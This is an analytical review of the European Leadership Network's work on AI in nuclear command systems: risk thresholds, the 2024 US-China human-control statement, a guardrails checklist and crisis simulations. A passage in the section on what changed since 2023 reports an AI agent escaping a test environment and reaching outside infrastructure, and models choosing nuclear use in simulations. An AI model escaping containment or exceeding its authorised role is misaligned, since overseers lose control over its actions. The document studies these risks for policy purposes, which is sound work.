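A year later Saltini had moved away from this approach. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that excluding certain types of advanced AI, or just promising human control, can create a false sense of security. They propose that states instead agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and each decide how to stay below it. They base this on the regulation of nuclear power stations, for which the US regulator set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release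 per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command they suggest, as an example, a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

This supplies the threshold that the 2023 framework lacked. Suppose an AI system falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss one in a hundred of these errors, human operators miss one in a hundred of those that get through, and leaders launch on one in a hundred of the warnings that reach them. The risk is then 1 in 10 million per year, exactly at the threshold. If operators trust the AI and miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000 per year.

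Nobody has good figures for any of these steps. Reactor engineers can learn from many years of operation and many small faults, but nuclear crises are rare. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which they will not if they all use the same AI data. Saltini and Pan accept that the risk may be impossible to quantify with confidence, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because failure would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

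### What has changed since 2023

Saltini's description of AI dates from 2023, when the obvious worry was that a model would give a confident but false answer, and that worry remains. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models in simulated crises chose to use nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Simulations differ from real command decisions, but the result supports ranking advice on courses of action near the top of the scale.

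AI systems now also carry out long tasks on their own. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin discusses an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. Gryazin does not think this proves that such a model could break into nuclear command systems, but wants barriers that stop AI tools from exceeding their authorised role. Saltini's three degrees of autonomy describe how much freedom designers intend to give a system. The possibility that a system takes more than intended would have to be classed under control of the model's behaviour, one item among many.

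The policy debate has also changed. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, held a discussion with more than 60 people from government, industry and research. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants took for granted that AI was already in parts of NC3 and discussed which uses were tolerable. They considered using AI to support decision-making a potentially extreme risk and using it in nuclear research a smaller one, much as Saltini's framework would suggest. One panellist added that slow human communication can calm a crisis. In January the US Defense Department had adopted an "AI-First" strategy to speed up military use of AI, which makes a voluntary American moratorium look less likely than it did in 2023.

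### From the launch to the European Union

The ELN and the Arms Control Association presented the report on the day it came out. The Arms Control Association's *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023) lists Matthew Sharp, who directed the State Department's Office of Multilateral and Nuclear Affairs, among the presenters. This is firm evidence that the findings reached an official responsible for the subject, though his department had funded them.

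On 21 March 2024 the ELN held a public event with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). Saltini spoke about Britain, Su about China, Shakirov about Russia, and Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations about France. VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024) records that all four thought the five states all rejected full automation but interpreted "human in the loop" differently. Su said there was no benchmark for how much AI in NC3 would be acceptable, or for what a rival might see as escalation. Shakirov proposed a common glossary and warned that the technology was inseparable from the politics around it.

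Su and Shakirov worked at Western institutions, in Stockholm and at Johns Hopkins University in the United States. Nobody on the panel was therefore speaking from inside Chinese or Russian policy circles, though this does not make Su's and Shakirov's reading of Chinese and Russian sources less expert. Some in the audience objected that a map of AI risks is only a snapshot. Saltini answered that states could apply the same measures to future systems. The categories would still apply, but someone would have to redo the assessment each time a model changes.

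In February 2025 the ELN republished a brief that Saltini had written for a seminar of an EU-funded consortium of think tanks. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) recommends that the EU lead international discussion of the subject, bring AI into NPT meetings and commission research on high-risk uses. It does not recommend the moratorium. It still calls for thresholds, to be set on the principle that no failure of AI should lead to catastrophe, but again gives no numbers.

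### The US-China statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

The Lima statement closely resembles what the ELN had proposed a year before. Saltini had recommended that governments discuss human control in bilateral talks, naming the US-China relationship as one of the two most important, and the British review had suggested a joint P5 pledge. But the statement covers only two of the five states and only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It includes no moratorium or risk assessment, and it does not address over-reliance on machines, which Saltini wanted the same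 talks to cover. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that it was not a formal agreement, since neither side made its restraint depend on the other's.

The dates make it unlikely that the ELN gave Washington the idea. The United States had already committed to human control in the 2022 working paper. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed requiring "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons", as quoted in the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The talks must therefore have begun around the time the ELN published its report, or earlier. More plausibly, the State Department funded the project because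 it already cared about the question.

China's change of position is harder to explain. In September 2024 it declined to sign a document at a summit in Seoul that used the broad "informing and executing" wording, and two months later it accepted a sentence about the decision alone. It may have accepted because the wording was narrower. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan about China's reasons, he told them to ask the Chinese, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). A Chinese participant in the ELN's second workshop could have reported something useful to Beijing, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

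Another unofficial dialogue has a better claim to have influenced the Lima statement. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation and had been a senior defence official under Biden, says in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that human control of nuclear launch decisions emerged as an area of agreement there. By then the two teams had met 11 times and published a glossary of the kind Shakirov wanted. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits these talks with laying the groundwork for the statement.

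That claim also comes from the organisation that benefits from it. Sullivan did not credit any unofficial dialogue in Lima, and he later called such talks valuable but no substitute for contact between governments. But one would expect him not to credit them publicly. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they let governments explore ideas with "total deniability".

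The ELN was not the only group advising all five states. In December 2023, a month after its report, experts from the same five countries met in Geneva and appealed for a joint P5 declaration to keep a human in the loop. The Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) describes that meeting as a rare independent initiative and does not mention the ELN's workshops. The five governments have not made such a declaration. Russia appears in the official record mainly as an obstacle. Sullivan recalls that it had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

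## Mid-2024 to 2026: tests of practical tools, talks on safeguards and the official response

In 2023 the ELN asked experts how AI might affect nuclear command. From mid-2024 it tried to give governments a checklist for their own systems, software that simulates a nuclear crisis, and arguments for reviewing the safeguards on their weapons.

### The checklist of July 2024

The checklist came from a London workshop in November 2023 and a second one the following spring. According to the European Leadership Network's *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (2024), experts met at the German Foreign Office on 10 and 11 April 2024 to decide its main elements.

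*Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) presented the resulting Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework. The framework covers the six technologies from the 2021 pilot workshop over a five-to-ten-year horizon. Although hypersonic missiles had worried participants in the March 2021 workshop, Bianco and Paul left them out, partly because some ballistic missiles already fly at hypersonic speeds.

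The full checklist is the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024). It lists 14 risks. Some come from the technology itself, such as malfunction, some from its users, such as automation bias, and others from relations between states, such as a rush to field untested systems before a rival does. It also lists 41 guardrails against these risks. Each guardrail is something a state should do or promise, with questions for officials to answer about their own systems.

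Bianco and Paul designed the guardrails for discussions with the "P3", meaning France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions are for states less willing to accept guardrails. Bianco and Paul don't name these states, but the other two members of the P5 are China and Russia. States without nuclear weapons could put the same questions to those that have them. A state can start working on the questions without negotiating with anyone first, which is sensible when arms control talks are making no progress, but its rivals may never see the answers.

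One guardrail is that a state should not delegate launch authority to a machine and that humans should keep control of the launch decision at all times. It is paired with the question of how the state monitors whether its human control works.

A state whose law allows only the president to order a launch would satisfy the guardrail immediately, but answering the question would take more work. Its officials might find that last year's exercises included ten false warnings from an AI system and that duty officers caught five of them. They would then know that the state has humans in the loop, but that they missed half of the system's mistakes. A related guardrail calls for human oversight of target identification, so the officials would also have to find out who or what drew up the options the president sees.

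Bianco and Paul don't say how many missed warnings would be too many. Many of their questions begin with phrases such as "how comprehensive" or "how robust", which invite officials to describe their department's work as comprehensive and robust. A better question, listed under the risk of overreliance, is whether the state has measurable indicators that its staff depend too much on the technology, because officials who answer yes can be expected to produce them.

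The framework also recommends a weaker measure than Saltini's moratorium, a public commitment by states to keep new technologies out of NC3 unless these are "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". Each state would decide for itself what meets that standard, so a government that already trusts its software could make the pledge without changing anything.

### Two simulations of a nuclear crisis

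On 29 and 30 October 2024, ELN members and outside specialists tried two AI prototypes that simulate nuclear decision-making. Adarga, which supplies AI software to the defence sector, built one, and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute at Charles Sturt University in Australia built the other. According to the *ELN workshop report* (2024), the tools were meant to simulate crises, show how new technologies affect decisions and assess whether the July framework reduces the risk.

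The experts praised the tools' potential to improve planning and leaders' awareness of a situation. The ELN concluded that the workshop had "reaffirmed" the risks it had already identified and supported the framework's measures. The ELN's account gives no attendance figures or test results.

Tests of the Australian prototype continued until February 2025. *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes what the prototype might become. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the institute that built the prototype. It covered only AI, offensive cyber weapons and deepfakes, so it could not test the framework's claims about all six technologies together.

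They call the prototype a digital twin, an engineering term for a virtual copy of a real object that updates as new data arrive. The twin of a jet engine, for example, takes readings from sensors on the engine. If it predicts that a part will fail in March and the part is still fine in June, the engineers know they have to correct the model.

An engineer's digital twin uses data from sensors, which nobody can attach to a future nuclear crisis. In a later workshop the tool ran a fixed, invented scenario, which makes it closer to a computerised war game. Pogrebna and colleagues propose a much larger system that would take in current intelligence and records of past crises, simulate cyberattacks on command systems and let officials rehearse their responses. It could also support fail-safe reviews.

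They warn that a state could use such a model to plan a nuclear war, or cite its output to justify striking first, and that its rivals would suspect this even if it were untrue. They recommend that the P5 discuss rules for responsible use, and they want the models to be as secure as NC3 itself. These two aims conflict, because the more accurately a model represents a state's command system, the less that state will want foreigners to inspect it.

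### Whether expert feedback can validate a simulation

Kersley reports that senior nuclear decision-makers and younger technical experts gave feedback on both tools. Experts can tell the designers, for example, that an order would go through a different office, or that no president would have the option on the screen. Such feedback can make a simulation more realistic, but it can't show that the simulation represents the risks accurately.

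If a model estimated that guardrails reduce the chance of nuclear use in a crisis from 20% to 10%, a retired general might find that plausible, but might find a fall from 2% to 1.9% equally plausible. There is no record of comparable crises to check either estimate against. Pogrebna and colleagues admit that data on nuclear crises are scarce and that researchers disagree about what drives them, or even which events count as crises.

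They suggest replaying past incidents, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Soviet false alarm of 1983, with one detail changed. (They attribute the 1983 alarm to radar, but it came from satellites.) This could be good training, but it is a weak way to validate a model. Designers who know how an incident ended can adjust the model until it produces that ending, and nobody knows what would have happened with the detail changed.

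Another proposal is to have AI generate the missing data. The ELN's *Strengthening the NPT* reports that a panel discussed this at an ELN event during the 2025 PrepCom, where delegates could try the prototype. Artificial data can help designers test whether software fails under unusual conditions. But the data reflect the assumptions of the system that generated them, so even a large number of invented crises provides little new evidence about real ones.

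Some better tests would take fairly little work. The ELN had two prototypes from different makers and could have run the same crisis through both. If a deepfake had made war much more likely in one and had almost no effect in the other, at least one would have been wrong. Agreement would have been weaker evidence, since both could share a mistake. The designers could also change one uncertain assumption at a time and publish how much the results move. The ELN does not report either exercise in its accounts of the workshop and the later tests.

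The process was also somewhat circular, because the ELN wrote the guardrails, helped to develop a tool for evaluating them, and then asked people drawn partly from its own network for their opinion of both. Kersley writes that the prototypes have "proven the value" of such tools for training, testing escalation scenarios and foresight. The published evidence shows that experts found them interesting and potentially useful, which is a reasonable result for an early prototype but much less than Kersley claims.

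### Human and machine bias

On 27 February 2026 the ELN published *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), which presents the results of a workshop on how human and machine errors interact. According to the report, the participants came from the United Kingdom, the European Union, North America and Australia, and included analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. The report does not give the date of the workshop or the number of participants.

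Groups went through the same simulated crisis three times:

1. In the first round they had intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussion, without disruptive technologies.
2. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption.
3. The third kept these and added warnings, based on the 2024 framework, at points where bias might enter a decision. The warnings did not recommend any action.

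This is the closest the ELN has come to an experiment on its own guardrails. The design is better than that of the 2023 exercises because each group can be compared with itself. But every group played the rounds in the same order, so by the third round people had already seen the crisis twice and might have made calmer decisions even without the warnings. Giving half the groups a third round without warnings would have separated the effect of the warnings from that of familiarity.

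In any case, Pogrebna and Paul do not report how many groups escalated in each round or whether the warnings helped. Their findings come from what participants said, and much of that concerned how real leaders would behave. The participants named seven human biases, which the report connects to four stages of a decision:

| Stage | Human biases | Main risk from the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a threat | Filling gaps in the evidence with existing beliefs | False alarms |
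| Interpreting it | Assuming the adversary acts in bad faith; seeing only one's own side as defensive | Wrong models |
| Discussing it | Deferring to senior or like-minded people; planning for the worst case | Selective trust |
| Deciding | Overconfidence; believing one can control escalation | Faulty inferences |

The participants showed some of these biases themselves. Before the simulation began, many assumed that any conciliatory signal would be a trick, and they quickly brought up the Russian tradition of military deception. None of the participants were listed as coming from Russia, so it seems no Russian was there to question this. A group of Western experts can recognise that it distrusts Russia but will find it harder to tell when that distrust is mistaken.

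Participants took the AI's output as reassurance when it agreed with their group, and were more likely to set it aside when it disagreed. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. This fits the mix of avoidance and excessive trust that Saltini saw in 2023, though there are no published measurements from either workshop.

A machine can strengthen a human bias by making a guess look precise. Participants worried that a leader who saw a low calculated probability of war might take risks they would otherwise avoid. Clear graphs could add to the effect even if nobody knew how the system had produced them. People also influence the results by choosing a model's training data and deciding which of its warnings deserve attention.

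The two can reinforce each other. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack. Analysts then report hostile preparations, and they are four times as likely to do so when the preparations are real as when they are not. The leader should now put the chance of attack at 80%. If an equally reliable and independent AI system reports the same thing, the figure rises to 94%. But if the system learned from those analysts' past judgements and reads the same images, it may only be repeating their mistake. The leader would then be 94% confident on evidence that supports little more than 80%, and might order the analysts to look for further signs of attack, which they would probably find.

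Pogrebna and Paul describe such a loop, but their workshop could show only part of it. Participants responded to a machine that others had built, and nothing in the report suggests that their choices retrained it. In places, the summary also makes stronger claims than the main text. It describes groupthink and deference to authority as "pervasive", while the main text records active disagreement in many groups.

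The report also notes that AI can reduce bias, for instance by presenting alternatives or making people state their assumptions. Whether it does probably depends on when people see its answer. If a group had to write down its own estimate first, its members would be less likely to mistake the AI's answer for confirmation of what they already thought. The workshop did not test this.

### Fail-safe reviews

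The framework recommends fail-safe reviews as a defence against malfunctions and cyberattacks, and the ELN has a separate project to promote them. The Arms Control Association's *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* gives American examples of the safeguards involved, most of which are unrelated to AI. They include weapon designs that would stop a terrorist from using a stolen bomb and limits on the president's sole authority to order nuclear use.

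The project started in spring 2024, while the United States was conducting its first such review in thirty years. The ELN set out to interest London, Paris, Moscow and NATO, and worked with NTI and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. That year it held one Track 1.5 dialogue each in London and Paris. Kersley says the dialogues clarified national positions and built trust, but does not say what the positions were.

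The ELN met Russian experts separately, online. Kersley says the purpose was to understand Russian attitudes to such reviews, and mentions no British or French officials at the meeting. It was therefore more a consultation than a dialogue between nuclear rivals, though the ELN could pass on what it learned.

AI was one of the reasons for the project. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Fail-Safe Review* lists AI and cyber threats among the dangers common to all nuclear-armed states. But Kersley's account of the London and Paris meetings does not mention AI, and the project's aims alone do not justify counting them as AI dialogues.

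In August 2025 the ELN published summaries of fail-safe workshops that it and its Asian partner held with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. Its description of the collection does not list Russia, which had declared the ELN undesirable five months earlier, or explain the omission.

The project has not yet been shown to have changed any government's practice. In April 2025 Pogrebna and colleagues wrote that the other four members of the P5 had not followed the American example. That October the ELN's Julia Berghofer was still making the case for it to France and the United Kingdom in a brief. A government could examine its safeguards in secret, and might have good reasons to.

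### What officials said about the framework

The ELN presented the framework at a side event during the 2024 PrepCom in Geneva. Kersley reports that two officials welcomed it as a "timely and practical tool" for reducing nuclear risk. They were the head of the Dutch foreign ministry's division for non-proliferation and disarmament and Alexandra Bell, then the US deputy assistant secretary for nuclear affairs.

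In the publicly available speech *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, Bell (2024) thanked the ELN and Germany and called the event's topics "incredibly important". Bell referred twice to "this Guardrails report", first for its suggestion that states can reduce risks on their own and then for its theme that everyone benefits from lower risks. The speech does not include the words "timely" and "practical". Bell may have used them in conversation, or they may have come from the Dutch official, whom Kersley neither names nor quotes.

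The speech is good evidence that a senior official knew of the report and cited it approvingly. It is a weaker endorsement than Kersley implies, because Bell praised the subject and some general themes rather than any particular guardrail. It also does not show that officials had adopted the report's tools. The ELN had published the report only six days earlier, and Bell looked forward to "reviewing your report in more detail" and considering how its tools might support American efforts.

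Most of the speech restated existing US policy, including the 2022 commitment to human control. Bell's example of a step states can take alone was the American fail-safe review, which Congress had already ordered. Kersley quotes this passage in the account of the fail-safe project but leaves out its opening words, "As this Guardrails report suggests", which credit the ELN.

Bianco and Paul asked the members of the NPT to issue a joint statement on the combined risks of new technologies and to set up a working group, with their framework as its starting point. They also asked the P5 to consider the framework in their talks on nuclear doctrine, and NATO's advisory group on new technologies to use it to set priorities. Nine months later, Pogrebna and colleagues again proposed an NPT working group, this time to study digital twins as well, and again asked the P5 to put new technologies on their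 agenda. Governments had probably not agreed to these two requests by then, since they were still being made.

The next opportunity was the NPT Review Conference in spring 2026. In January the ELN published *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, a commentary by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) argued that discussing emerging technologies could help treaty members move past stagnant debates.

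On 30 April, the UN's disarmament office and South Korea held a youth-led side event to the conference in New York on nuclear weapons and new technologies, where Ebo gave the UN's welcome (*Future-Proofing the NPT*, 2026). Governments and campaigners hold side events on many subjects, and delegates do not negotiate at them, so the event is evidence of interest in the problem but not that the treaty's members took up the ELN's proposals.
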